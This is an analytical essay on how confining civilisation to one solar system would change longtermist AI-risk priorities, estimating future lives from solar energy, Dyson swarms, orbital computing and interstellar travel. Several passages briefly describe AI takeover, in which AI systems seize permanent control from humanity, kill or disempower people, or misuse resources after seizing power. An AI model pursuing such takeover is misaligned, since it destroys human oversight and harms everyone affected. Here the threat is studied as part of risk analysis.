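# AI risk priorities if the future is confined to one solar system

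## The argument from astronomical waste, and what changes with one solar system

Astronomical waste is the value lost when resources in space that could support good lives go unused because of delay or catastrophe. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that loss and concluded that people who want to do as much good as possible should work above all on keeping civilisation safe. His argument became a common one for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. Longtermists often use it to defend work on AI safety, since they think advanced AI is one way the future could go wrong.

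Nearly all the lives Bostrom counts would be lived around other stars. If civilisation never settles another star, those lives drop out of the total, and the question is whether the remaining ones would still support the same conclusions about AI.

### Bostrom's calculation

The numbers are too long to write out, so people who work on the subject use powers of ten. 10^13 is a one followed by thirteen zeros, or ten trillion. Multiplying two powers of ten means adding their exponents (10^13 × 10^10 = 10^23), and dividing means subtracting them. Each step of one in the exponent is a factor of ten, so 10^25 is ten trillion times smaller than 10^38, though it may look about two-thirds as large. For comparison, roughly 8 × 10^9 people are alive now, and *How many lives does the future hold?* (Toby Newberry, 2021) gives around 10^11 as the number who have ever lived.

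Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13 stars. He then imagines a civilisation that builds a planet-sized computer around each star, powered by that star. The inhabitants would be digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers and whose welfare counts morally. He assumes that each computer performs 10^42 operations per second, a figure from an unpublished manuscript by R. J. Bradbury. He cites estimates that a human brain performs about 10^17 operations per second or fewer, and he thinks that simulating enough of the surroundings to give a mind ordinary human experiences would add little to the computation needed.

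One star could run 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^25 minds at a time, so 10^13 stars could run 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, about 10^38 potential lives are lost for each century the supercluster stays empty. Bostrom also gives this loss as 10^29 lives per second.

For readers who doubt that a computer could be conscious, Bostrom gives a second version that counts only biological people. He supposes that an average star could sustain 10^10 of them. The supercluster could then sustain 10^23 people, and the loss would be more than 10^13 potential lives per second.

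These inputs are all estimates. Bostrom tried to keep them low, and he set aside an earlier estimate of 10^46 lives per century, by Milan Ćirković, because it assumed that a civilisation could use all the lost entropy. He defends the remaining guesswork by arguing that only the hugeness of the numbers matters. That seems fair as far as it goes, because a figure with 38 zeros would still be enormous after a millionfold reduction.

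The argument depends more on its moral premises. Bostrom assumes that the future lives would be worth living, that a person's welfare counts just as much when many other happy people exist, and that a life counts just as much if it comes later. He allows the last two assumptions to be loosened somewhat, so people can accept the argument without accepting utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total wellbeing. But anyone who cares only about people who already exist, or who will exist anyway, will reach a different conclusion.

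### Safety before speed

Bostrom argues that preventing existential catastrophe matters more than advancing technology quickly, although a loss of 10^29 lives per second of delay would, taken alone, seem to favor speed. He summarizes his advice to utilitarians as "Minimize existential risk!", meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Nothing that people do now could plausibly shift the date of settlement by more than years or decades, while galaxies last for billions of years. A delay would therefore lose a small fraction of the available time, while a catastrophe that prevented settlement would lose all of it.

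Later writers have mostly kept this conclusion but dropped the point about delay. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, authors who use the phrase to support longtermism typically mean the loss from a failed or flawed expansion, and seldom the loss from a late one.

In its modern form the argument is a product:

**value of an action = change in the probability of catastrophe × value of the future**

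The formula comes from expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p, and the future has value V if it is avoided and C if it occurs. The expected value of the future is then (1 − p)V + pC. Lowering p by d raises this sum by d × (V − C). For extinction, C is about zero, so the gain is about d × V.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the view that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. In its example, a project cuts the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8. If 10^14 people are still to come, the project is worth 10^-8 × 10^14 = 10^6, or a million lives saved. If 10^24 people are still to come, the same project is worth 10^16 lives. Its effect on the risk is the same in both cases, so the 10^10-fold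 difference comes entirely from the size of the future.

The size of the future, measured in lives, is the number of stars multiplied by the lives per star per century and the number of centuries. Staying in one solar system sets the number of stars to one. It may also change the number of centuries, since a civilisation spread across many stars might last for a longer or shorter time than one around a single star.

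AI affects both the probability of catastrophe and C. Greaves and MacAskill describe two long-term worries about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. One is AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own permanently take control from humanity and either kill everyone or keep people powerless. The other is entrenched bad rule, in which an authoritarian government gets superintelligence first, uses it to dominate the world, and eventually hands power to an AI successor that never ages and can copy itself. If humanity goes extinct, C is near zero. But a takeover or a permanent dictatorship may leave a large and long-lived population, because a ruler with almost any ambition has reasons to gather resources and workers. If those workers are digital minds and their lives go badly, C can fall below zero, which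 makes V − C larger than V, the value of a good future.

### Four baselines

How much a given reduction in risk is worth depends, then, on which future one puts into the formula. Four are useful for comparison.

The present-people baseline counts only what is at stake for people alive now. Bostrom used a version of it in 2003 to estimate that sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of some six billion lives. He put that loss in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease, which would make extinction risk a very important concern but not the only one.

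The Earth baseline covers everyone who would ever live if civilisation never lives beyond Earth. Under the solar-system baseline, civilisation may use everything around the Sun but never settles another star. It could, for instance, build a Dyson swarm, a large number of collectors orbiting a star to capture much of its light.

Under the cosmic baseline, civilisation spreads to the galaxies it can reach. These lie within what the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), named the affectable universe, the part of the universe that something leaving Earth today could ever reach at up to the speed of light. It is finite because the expansion of space is accelerating, so light sent now will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Bostrom's supercluster is a tiny part of it.

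Ord also estimates the power, in watts, that a civilisation could draw on at each scale. This is cruder than counting lives, but it needs no assumptions about minds or population.

| Baseline | Who counts | Power, from Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Present people | People alive now | 1.2 × 10^13 W (what humanity controls today) |
| Earth | Everyone who ever lives on Earth | 2 × 10^17 W (the sunlight Earth intercepts) |
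| Solar system | Everyone who ever lives around the Sun | 4 × 10^26 W (the Sun's whole output) |
| Cosmic | Everyone who ever lives in the affectable universe | 4 × 10^46 W |

Dividing one row by another shows that a civilisation that stays around the Sun has 2 × 10^9 times the power available to one that stays on Earth, but only 1/10^20 of the power available in the cosmos. The estimates of total future lives that Greaves and MacAskill take from Newberry also leave a wide gap on either side of the solar system: 10^14 for an Earthbound civilisation, 10^27 to 10^30 for the solar system, and 10^45 for a Milky Way full of digital minds.

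### Does one star leave any astronomical argument?

Not everyone thinks the middle ground matters much. *Why is it valuable to know whether space colonization is feasible?* (Ruby, 2019), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, sets out Bostrom's argument and then varies the number of stars. Ruby suggested that civilisation might have 10^17 stars if it can colonise the whole reachable universe (Ord's later count is at least ten thousand times higher). If it cannot leave its own system, it has one star, and Ruby concluded that there would then "be no astronomical argument at all".

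Ruby made a milder claim in the same answer, that weaker grounds for expecting settlement mean a weaker case for prioritising existential risk. Anyone who accepts the product formula would find this hard to dispute. The stronger claim seems to rest on the number of stars alone, which is only one of several factors in Bostrom's calculation. With one star instead of 10^13, the digital version of his calculation still gives 10^25 lives per century, about 10^15 times the number of people alive today.

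The same substitution in Bostrom's biological version leaves only 10^10 people, which is close to the present population. Ruby has a point here, since a civilisation of that size would be astronomical only in how long it might last. The claim therefore depends heavily on whether digital minds are possible and, if they are not, on whether far more biological people could live around the Sun than Bostrom's round number allows.

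Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), objected to the cosmic figures on different grounds. His essay *The Moral Value of the Far Future* (2014) explains how he thought such arguments should affect a donor's choices. He saw no obvious analytical flaw in Bostrom's reasoning and gave it some weight. But it relies on specific predictions about the distant future that, as far as he could tell, had little support beyond speculation. He therefore did not consider it "robust" and thought it irrational to let it dominate his decisions.

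Part of his evidence was historical. He thought the developments that look best in hindsight, such as the steam engine, came from people pursuing tangible benefits, and he knew of few great successes by people acting on uncertain arguments about the far future. The comparison is loose because it leaves out how many people tried the second approach. He still regarded reducing global catastrophic risks as a promising field for philanthropy, but he rejected the inference that an enormous future implies a single overriding priority.

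Leaving out other stars partly meets this objection because it removes one speculative prediction, though digital minds and a civilisation that survives for millions of years are speculative too. Karnofsky also doubted that seeing "overwhelming" rather than merely "large" value in future generations would lead people to act differently, because either way they must compare uncertain long-term projects with good they can do now. If he is right, Ruby's worry matters much less in practice, since someone who moves from the cosmic baseline to the solar-system baseline still sees very large value in the future and might keep funding the same things.

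### Why a civilisation might stay around one star

The simplest reason the future might be confined to one solar system is that travel to other stars may be impossible, or so hard that nobody ever manages it. Ruby suggested that belief in interstellar settlement may rest on ignorance of the obstacles. A physical barrier would stop everyone, including an AI that had taken control from humanity, so neither a good outcome nor a bad one could spread beyond the solar system.

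A civilisation might also be able to reach other stars but choose not to. JordanStone (2025), a PhD student, gives a reason in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. Some conceivable dangers, such as self-replicating machines built to destroy, could spread through a whole galaxy, and each independent settlement adds another group that might release one. On this view, the first ships may have to wait, perhaps for a long time, until a very effective system of government exists. Confinement by choice is less secure than confinement by physics, because later generations could reverse the decision and an AI that seized power would have no reason to respect it. The calculation therefore still has to include other stars, at least as resources that an AI could misuse after a takeover.

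Finally, other civilisations may colonise significant parts of space before humans arrive. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the larger the region considered, the less certain one can be that this won't happen. In that case, the stars would be out of humanity's reach but would not necessarily go to waste. If their inhabitants live well, that value does not depend on what happens on Earth, and preventing a catastrophe here protects only the part of the future that humans would have made themselves.

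## How many lives one solar system could hold

Bostrom's one-star figures for people and for digital minds are too far apart to serve as an estimate. Newberry's more careful estimate for the solar system ranges from 10^27 lives, assuming everyone is biological, to 10^30, assuming digital minds. Each total is the product of a few inputs, so it is easy to recalculate, and some of the arithmetic needs correcting.

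### Newberry's estimate, step by step

Newberry first estimates the number of future lives on Earth, assuming that the population stays at about 11 billion, the United Nations projection for 2100, and that each life lasts a century. If humanity faced only natural hazards, it would probably last about a million years, or 10^4 centuries. That makes 1.1 × 10^10 × 10^4, or about 10^14, more lives.

Newberry assumes that energy limits the solar system's population. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches Earth. If people used sunlight no more efficiently than they do now, about 2 × 10^9 × 10^10 = 2 × 10^19 people could live at once. Each person's share of the Sun's output would be about 20 megawatts, as much as a few large wind turbines produce. This share is so large because most of the light that reaches Earth falls on sea, cloud and desert. People in purpose-built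 habitats could presumably live on far less.

Newberry assumes such a civilisation would last at least a million years, since settling space wouldn't stop anyone from living on Earth, and at most five billion years, when the Sun's long steady phase ends. He treats every length in between as equally likely, which gives an average of 2.5 billion years, or 2.5 × 10^7 centuries. At 2 × 10^19 lives per century, the total is 5 × 10^26 lives, which he rounds to 10^27.

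Newberry supposes that each digital mind runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, and that digital minds get 1% of the Sun's output. That is 4 × 10^24 watts, enough for 2 × 10^23 minds at a time, or 5 × 10^30 lives over 2.5 × 10^7 centuries. Newberry rounds at each step and gives 10^23 minds and 10^30 lives.

Bostrom's estimate of 10^25 minds per star is a hundred times higher than Newberry's. If Bostrom's computer used all the light of a star like the Sun, each mind would have 40 watts, so the difference comes almost entirely from Newberry counting only 1% of the light.

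The table sets Newberry's printed totals beside a recalculation of the biological ones, which uses the steps described in the report.

| Region | Average duration | Biological lives, printed | Biological lives, recalculated | Digital lives, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 million years | 10^14 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar system | 2.5 billion years | 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 2.5 trillion years | 10^36 | 5 × 10^40 | 10^45 |
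| Affectable universe | 2.5 trillion years | 10^45 | 2 × 10^50 | 10^54 |

In Newberry's printed figures, the cosmos holds 10^18 times as many biological lives as the solar system and 10^24 times as many digital ones. These ratios should be about the same, because the number of stars and galaxies doesn't depend on the kind of mind. The error seems to start with the Milky Way estimate. Newberry multiplies the solar system's capacity of 2 × 10^19 biological people at a time by the number of stars in the galaxy, at least 10^11, and prints 10^25 when the product is at least 2 × 10^30. This also affects the figure for the affectable universe, which Newberry calculates by multiplying the Milky Way's capacity by about four billion galaxies.

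Correcting the slip gives a biological ratio of about 4 × 10^23, close to the digital one. Ord's 10^20-fold gap in power leads to a similar figure, 10^23, because on Newberry's assumptions a cosmic civilisation would also last a thousand times longer. The ratio is therefore around 10^24 for both biological and digital minds, and 10^18 understates how much confinement to one star would reduce the number of future lives.

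Newberry's text and table also differ by a factor of ten on the biological totals for the Milky Way and the affectable universe. The cause is clear for at least the affectable universe: the text uses a duration of 50 trillion years, having earlier used 2.5 trillion.

Another figure is harder to reproduce. To show that even a sceptic should expect a huge future, Newberry imagines an "extremely conservative reader" who thinks humanity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of filling the solar system and no chance of going further. This reader expects a trillionth of future resources to support digital minds, each needing a billionth of what a biological person needs. Newberry puts the expected total at 10^28 lives.

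The printed inputs seem to give far fewer lives than Newberry's 10^28. The biological part is 10^-4 × 10^27 = 10^23 lives. The digital part is 10^23 × 10^-12 × 10^9 = 10^20, which adds almost nothing. Newberry's figure comes from a linked Monte Carlo model, which draws inputs at random many times and averages the results. The model may have used different settings from those in the table. A digital share of 10^-4 instead of 10^-12 would produce 10^28. Newberry's point still holds with the smaller number, since 10^23 is a billion times the total for an Earthbound future.

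### Which input matters most

For digital minds, the whole estimate fits in one line:

**lives = (Sun's output × share used ÷ watts per mind) × number of centuries**

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at Newberry's values, which give 5 × 10^30 lives. The totals and ranges are new calculations, except for the range of years.

| Input | Newberry's value | Pessimistic value | Lives | Optimistic value | Lives | Spread |
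|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2.5 billion years | 1 million years | 2 × 10^27 | 5 billion years | 10^31 | 5 thousand |
| Power per mind | 20 watts | 70,000 watts | 10^27 | 0.02 watts | 5 × 10^33 | 3.5 million |
| Share of sunlight | 1% | 1 terawatt in total | 10^18 | 100% | 5 × 10^32 | 400 trillion |

Duration matters least here, though the range leaves out civilisations that destroy themselves early. Newberry's even spread between one million and five billion years is rather optimistic. It implies only about a 1 in 550 chance that a civilisation which fills the solar system then lasts less than ten million years. If each tenfold step in duration were equally likely instead, the median would fall to about 70 million years. The average would fall only to about 590 million, because a few very long futures account for most of it. The expected number of lives would drop by a factor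 of four.

The pessimistic value for power comes from present hardware. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10^15 operations per second. Bostrom allowed 10^17 operations per second for a human mind, so one mind would need a hundred of these chips and 70,000 watts. If Bostrom's figure is right, the brain performs the same computation on 20 watts, which shows that 3,500 times greater efficiency is possible.

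Physics would allow much greater efficiency. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. A mind that erased 10^17 bits per second would need at least 0.0003 watts. Real operations erase more than one bit each, and nobody has a design that comes near the limit, so the table's 0.02 watts only illustrates what might be possible.

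How much computation a conscious mind needs is also unknown. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, gets round this by counting AI systems with observable traits such as agency, personality and intelligence. He estimates their number over the coming decades from likely uses and, separately, from the supply of chips. That makes sense for the near future, but anyone who wants a total for billions of years has to guess at the power per mind. (Whether such systems would matter morally is a further question.)

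The share of sunlight used affects the total far more than any other factor. The pessimistic value, one terawatt (10^12 watts), is what a civilisation might use if its space industry never got beyond Earth orbit. In the Google proposal *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues think that terawatts of computing could fit in the band of low orbits where satellites get almost constant sunshine. One terawatt is less than a hundred-trillionth of the Sun's output. Whether the solar system could hold 10^18 lives or 10^30 depends mostly on whether anyone could build a much larger system.

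### Taking Mercury apart

The usual proposal for capturing a star's light is a Dyson swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how to build one from the planet Mercury. Their swarm would power the launch of probes to other galaxies, but the construction would be the same for a civilisation that stayed in its own solar system.

Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10^23 kilograms. If half of it became mirrors covering a sphere as wide as Mercury's orbit, there would be 3.9 kilograms for each square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the real mirrors to be much thinner, perhaps a thousandth of a millimetre, with stiffer struts to support them.

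The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power and that a tenth of this power is used to launch material off the planet, which takes about nine megajoules per kilogram. They also assume that half the material is suitable for collectors, and that making the collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, so the mining speeds up.

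On these assumptions, the first square kilometre of solar collectors can power the launch of about 34 kilograms of material per second. In five years, that is enough material for nearly 700 square kilometres of new collectors. If the collector area grows by a factor of 700 every five years, it takes six rounds, or about 30 years, to surround the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own calculation, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the planet is removed in the last four years.

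Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details hardly matter as long as the loop works. This seems right for the schedule, since the project would still take only a few centuries if each round took fifty years instead of five. The estimate depends mainly on machines being able to do all of the work, including building more machines and factories, without people. They assume outright that any task humans can perform can be automated. Anyone who doubts that has good reason to doubt the 31-year estimate too.

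Older objections mostly concern energy. According to *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), the physicist Freeman Dyson noted that taking apart a planet the size of Jupiter would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. The same paper says construction would probably take much more than a thousand years and describes a bootstrap problem, since the builders need the energy before they have the swarm. Mercury would take far less energy to dismantle than Jupiter. Pulling all its material apart would take 1.8 × 10^30 joules (its binding energy), which the Sun gives off in 78 minutes. The growing loop of collectors is meant to solve the bootstrap problem.

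Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* includes a calculation by the Forbes writer Alex Knapp, which suggests that the collectors would take 174 years to repay the energy spent on dismantling Mercury. If Knapp used the same binding energy, his collectors must deliver less than a millionth of the Sun's output. A payback time of 174 years makes almost no difference to a total that runs over billions of years.

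Heat looks like a more serious problem. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a worry about cooling Mercury's core, and thequantummilkman's blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* sets out to criticise this part of their paper. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, nine-tenths of the energy is not used to lift material. If all of that nine-tenths became heat on Mercury, it would amount to roughly 1.6 × 10^31 joules, mostly released in the last four years. To radiate heat that fast, the surface would have to be over 10,000 °C, which is hotter than the surface of the Sun.

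If the builders held the surface at about 700 °C, the work would take more than 100,000 years, unless they processed most of the material elsewhere or added huge radiators. So the 31-year figure is probably far too short for a whole planet. But 100,000 years is a tiny part of 2.5 billion years, so the delay barely changes the number of lives.

A civilisation could preserve its swarm by maintaining it, but could not stop maintenance for long. Project Dyson (2026), an amateur design project, quotes a paper by the astronomer Brian Lacki, who expects collisions to destroy most unmaintained swarms "within a few million years", about a thousandth of the time Newberry allows.

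### Running computers on 1% of the Sun

Computers in space would have to shed heat as well as capture light, because they turn almost all the power they use into heat. In space, the only way to lose that heat is to radiate it. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study of the engineering and costs from an AI research group, estimates that light carbon-fibre radiators could shed about 175 watts per kilogram. Radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13.

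If radiators shed 175 watts per kilogram, digital minds using 1% of the Sun's output would need 2.2 × 10^22 kilograms of them, or about a fifteenth of Mercury's mass. With space-station radiators, they would need about nine-tenths of Mercury's mass. Using all the Sun's light would take nearly seven times Mercury's mass even with the better design, so the builders would have to break up a larger planet. Forethought was considering equipment in Earth orbit, and equipment closer to the Sun would also need shade. Still, Newberry's 1% looks physically reasonable and 100% does not, at least for computers that need to stay about as cool as today's.

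The builders could use asteroids instead of dismantling a planet. The main belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, less than 1% of Mercury's. That is plenty for thin mirrors, but if made into radiators, it could shed the heat from only about 0.1% of the Sun's output. This would still be enough for 2 × 10^22 minds at brain-like efficiency, ignoring the mass of the chips. That total is within about a factor of ten of Newberry's.

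### Room for people

Biological people face a different limit, the supply of materials. Newberry expects them to live mostly in built habitats, since building away from a planet's gravity takes less energy and avoids weather. The population estimate of 2 × 10^19 is based only on energy, but people also need walls, air, soil and protection from radiation.

Mercury's mass divided among 2 × 10^19 people is about 16 tonnes each. A 1975 NASA summer study designed the Stanford torus, a rotating habitat for 10,000 people, with a mass of about ten million tonnes, or a thousand tonnes per person. Nearly all of that mass was radiation shielding. At that rate, Mercury could supply habitats for 3 × 10^17 people and the asteroid belt for 2 × 10^15. Housing Newberry's 2 × 10^19 people would take more than three times the mass of Earth. Larger habitats need less shielding per person, so the true limit may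 be higher, but Newberry's estimate is less conservative than it looks for biological people.

It may be hard to get even the first million people to live away from Earth. Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, set out the obstacles in *A City on Mars* (2023). Nobody has had a child in space or knows whether a child could develop normally in low gravity. The longest single stay in orbit lasted less than 15 months, and almost all long stays have been close enough to Earth for its magnetic field to block much of the radiation. Sealed ecosystems have a poor record. When eight people spent two years inside Biosphere 2 in Arizona in the early 1990s, the organisers had to pump in oxygen.

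The Weinersmiths recommend waiting and doing much more research first. They do not claim that settlement is impossible, and they are mainly arguing with people who want a city on Mars within a few decades. Newberry's argument only requires settlement at some point in the coming millennia, and a delay of a thousand years would make almost no difference to it. The Weinersmiths' case matters more for who would fill the solar system, because the problems with bones, pregnancies and closed ecosystems affect biological settlers but not software. If their doubts are right, the solar-system baseline depends even more on digital minds.

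### What computing in orbit shows so far

Companies have started to put AI hardware in space, which makes part of this testable. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four of its AI chips. *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the chips can run for about 15 minutes before they have to cool down. Radiation seems to be less of a problem than might be expected. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested one of Google's chips in a proton beam, its memory showed irregularities only at nearly three times the dose expected over a five-year mission.

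SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for a much larger project, with a million data-centre satellites and 100 gigawatts of new AI computing per year (*The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, 2026). Blue Origin applied for 51,600 satellites. The FCC approved SpaceX's request on 25 November 2026, despite concerns from the Secure World Foundation and the American Astronomical Society about collisions, re-entering satellites and interference with astronomy (*FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). SpaceX must begin by November 2033 and have half the satellites in orbit by November 2038 (Newsweek, *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*, 2026). Six days after the approval, Nvidia announced a computing platform for these satellites (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026).

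Forethought expects orbital data centres to match the cost of those on the ground when launches cost about $100 per kilogram, compared with roughly $1,500 now. It thinks that without transformative AI, orbital data centres are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030, though they could house much of the new capacity built during the 2030s. Its slow scenario has about 4 gigawatts in orbit in 2031, while its fast one has up to 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

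All this is tiny compared with 1% of the Sun's output. If SpaceX added 100 gigawatts every year, it would need nearly 40 trillion years to reach that level. Launching the material from Earth would also be unaffordable. Forethought puts the lowest plausible launch cost at around $10 per kilogram, and at that price launching the radiators alone would cost about two billion years of today's world economic output. Factories in space would have to build the swarm from material found in space, and build more factories too.

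Nobody has tried that step, and we can learn little about it from satellites launched from Earth, though we can learn something about upkeep. Forethought estimates that an orbital data centre would lose about 9% of its computing capacity each year because nobody can replace the failed chips. At that rate, half would be gone in just over seven years. A long-lived swarm therefore needs robotic repair as much as robotic construction.

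A smaller swarm might come sooner. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) describes solar satellites built on Mars that could supply enough power for Earth about fifty years after the first spacecraft left. That would still be over a hundred billion times less power than Newberry's 1%.

How long the gap would take to close depends on the pace of industrial growth. Humanity now controls about 1.2 × 10^13 watts, by Ord's count, so reaching 4 × 10^24 watts would take 38 doublings, or about 900 years at 3% growth a year. If AI systems and robots could double industrial capacity every five years, it would take 190 years, and with a doubling every year it would take 38. No one has shown that such growth could continue through 38 doublings, and heat would slow the later ones. But even 900 years is so short compared with a million that the speed of AI-driven growth has almost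 no effect on the total, though it matters a great deal for who is in control when the building happens.

### Low, middle and high values

The estimates that follow assume that civilisation does manage to settle the solar system. If it fails, the Earth baseline of 10^14 lives applies.

| Value | What happens | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Only biological people, in heavily shielded habitats built from the asteroid belt, for one million years | 2 × 10^19 |
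| Middle | Digital minds on 1% of sunlight at 20 watts each, for half a million years | 10^27 |
| High | The same minds for 2.5 billion years | 5 × 10^30 |

Quite different futures lead to the middle value of about 10^27. Newberry's biological total is about that size, and so is the total for digital minds that last the full 2.5 billion years but never become more efficient than an H100. One large disappointment would reduce the high value to around 10^27, but it would take several at once to reach the low value.

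The total could exceed the high value of 5 × 10^30. Using all the Sun's light for five billion years would support about 10^33 lives at 20 watts each, and more efficient minds would raise that further. But capturing that much light would require taking apart a planet much larger than Mercury, and even the high value depends on machines that can maintain themselves for longer than complex life has existed on Earth. The low value is still 200,000 times the Earth baseline, and reaching it would not require digital minds or taking apart a planet.

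## Whether civilisation could settle other stars

A civilisation that had filled the solar system would have far more energy than it needed to reach another star. The doubts are mostly about whether it could make a spacecraft that would leave the Sun at high speed, survive the dust on the way, slow down, still work after centuries, and then build an industry from whatever it found.

Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, has travelled 172 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun in nearly 50 years. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light years away, or about 270,000 times the Earth-Sun distance. In *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, the astronomer Bailer-Jones (2026) calculates that a probe would need to travel at 8.5% of the speed of light, about 1,500 times Voyager's speed, to get there in 50 years.

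He also points out that much of the difficulty comes from wanting to arrive within a human lifetime. At 1% of light speed, the trip would take 425 years and crossing the whole Milky Way would take about ten million years, which is still short compared with the billions of years in Newberry's estimates. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) quotes Freeman Dyson's view that interstellar travel is "a problem of motivation and not of physics". His view is more convincing for slow probes than for fast ones.

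### Getting up to speed

Rockets are inefficient because most of their fuel goes into pushing the rest of the fuel. In empty space:

**change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)**

The natural logarithm, ln, grows very slowly. The best chemical fuel has an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km/s, so a rocket that was 99% fuel would gain only about 21 km/s. (Bailer-Jones prints 13.5 km/s, which is the answer for 95%.)

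Nuclear reactions release about ten million times as much energy per kilogram as chemical reactions. Project Daedalus, a British design study from the 1970s, would have used them to send 450 tonnes of payload past a nearby star at 12% of light speed. The ship would have weighed over 50,000 tonnes, nearly all of it fuel, and its lasers would have ignited 250 fusion pellets per second for four years. According to Bailer-Jones, laser fusion has so far yielded about one ten-thousandth as much energy per pellet, at one or two pellets a day.

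The main alternative is to leave the engine behind and push a light sail with a laser. Accelerating a ten-gram sail to 8.5% of light speed takes only about 11 gigawatt-hours. But today's most powerful long-running lasers would need nearly 500 days to supply that energy, and the beam would spread far wider than the sail long before then. The laser therefore has to deliver the energy within minutes, which requires around 100 gigawatts and an array about a kilometre across.

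Breakthrough Starshot was a plan to build such a laser and use it to send gram-scale probes past Alpha Centauri at 20% of light speed. The billionaire Yuri Milner pledged $100 million to it in 2016. According to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, the project is on hold. Kelvin Long, who worked on it, thinks the price of laser power must fall from about $100 per watt to between one and five cents. That would cut the cost of 100 gigawatts from about $10 trillion to a few billion dollars. Philip Lubin, whose research inspired the plan, expects a launch to take another 30 to 50 years of very hard work.

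Benford (2026), who led Starshot's sail team, disputes in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* that the project failed. He says it was paused in 2024 after finding credible solutions to the main problems. He puts spending at $25 million, compared with Lubin's figure of $4.5 million. But he agrees that the solutions exist only as concepts and still need experiments, so he and Lubin disagree more about how to judge the project than about what anyone has built. Starshot's probes could not have settled another star system because they had no way to stop.

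Armstrong and Sandberg designed a system for settlement in 2013, in which a Dyson swarm powers electromagnetic guns that launch the probes, so each probe carries only the fuel it needs to stop. They assume that the guns turn half the energy they use into motion. Even at 40,000 times Earth's gravity, the acceleration planned for Starshot's sail, a gun would need to be about 35 million kilometres long to reach half the speed of light, or 11,500 kilometres long to reach 1% of it. Armstrong and Sandberg mention lasers and particle beams as ways to avoid long barrels.

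### Getting through the dust

At these speeds, even a speck of dust can damage a spacecraft. Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, calculated the damage to a Starshot probe flying at 20% of light speed. Gas atoms would damage quartz to a depth of about 0.1 millimetres and would do much less harm to graphite. Dust grains would make small craters that together remove about half a millimetre of the surface, or up to about 1.5 millimetres if the route is as dusty as measurements allow. Heat from the impacts would also melt material further down. Hoang and colleagues recommend a needle-shaped probe shielded by one to three millimetres of graphite.

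A single large dust grain could destroy a probe. For a one-gram probe, the critical size is about 15 micrometres, and the standard model of interstellar dust puts the chance of hitting such a grain at around 10^-50. But there seem to be more large grains near the Sun than this model predicts. Hoang and colleagues use measurements of interstellar meteoroids to estimate a chance of about 8 × 10^-8 for grains over 10 micrometres. Another model gives about 1 in 100 for grains over 5 micrometres, which could destroy a smaller probe, though they expect the true risk to be much lower. Even at the highest of these estimates, sending a few spare probes would solve the problem.

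These are calculations, and nobody has tested dust impacts at even 5% of light speed. *Electromagnetic forces on a relativistic spacecraft in the interstellar medium* (2017) describes how magnetic fields between the stars could turn a probe in flight, which would increase the damage. Flying slower would reduce it, since a grain delivers 400 times less energy at 1% of light speed than at 20%.

For trips between galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg skip the shield and send spares:

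**probes needed per galaxy = e^(distance × cross-section × density of dangerous grains)**

At 99% of light speed, this gives about 31 probes, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40. The number grows exponentially with dust density, so space ten times dustier would require almost 10^15 probes. They name dust as one of the two most vulnerable parts of their design.

Their assumption that every probe folds down to a cross-section of one square centimetre also looks optimistic. At the density of water, a 15-tonne probe that thin would be 150 kilometres long. Their heavier probes would have to be wider, and they would almost certainly need shields.

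### Slowing down

The payload in this design is a 30-gram replicator, a machine that can copy itself and build other things. Armstrong and Sandberg consider three engines for bringing it to a stop. The table's figures for the share of the affectable universe are new calculations based on the distances they give.

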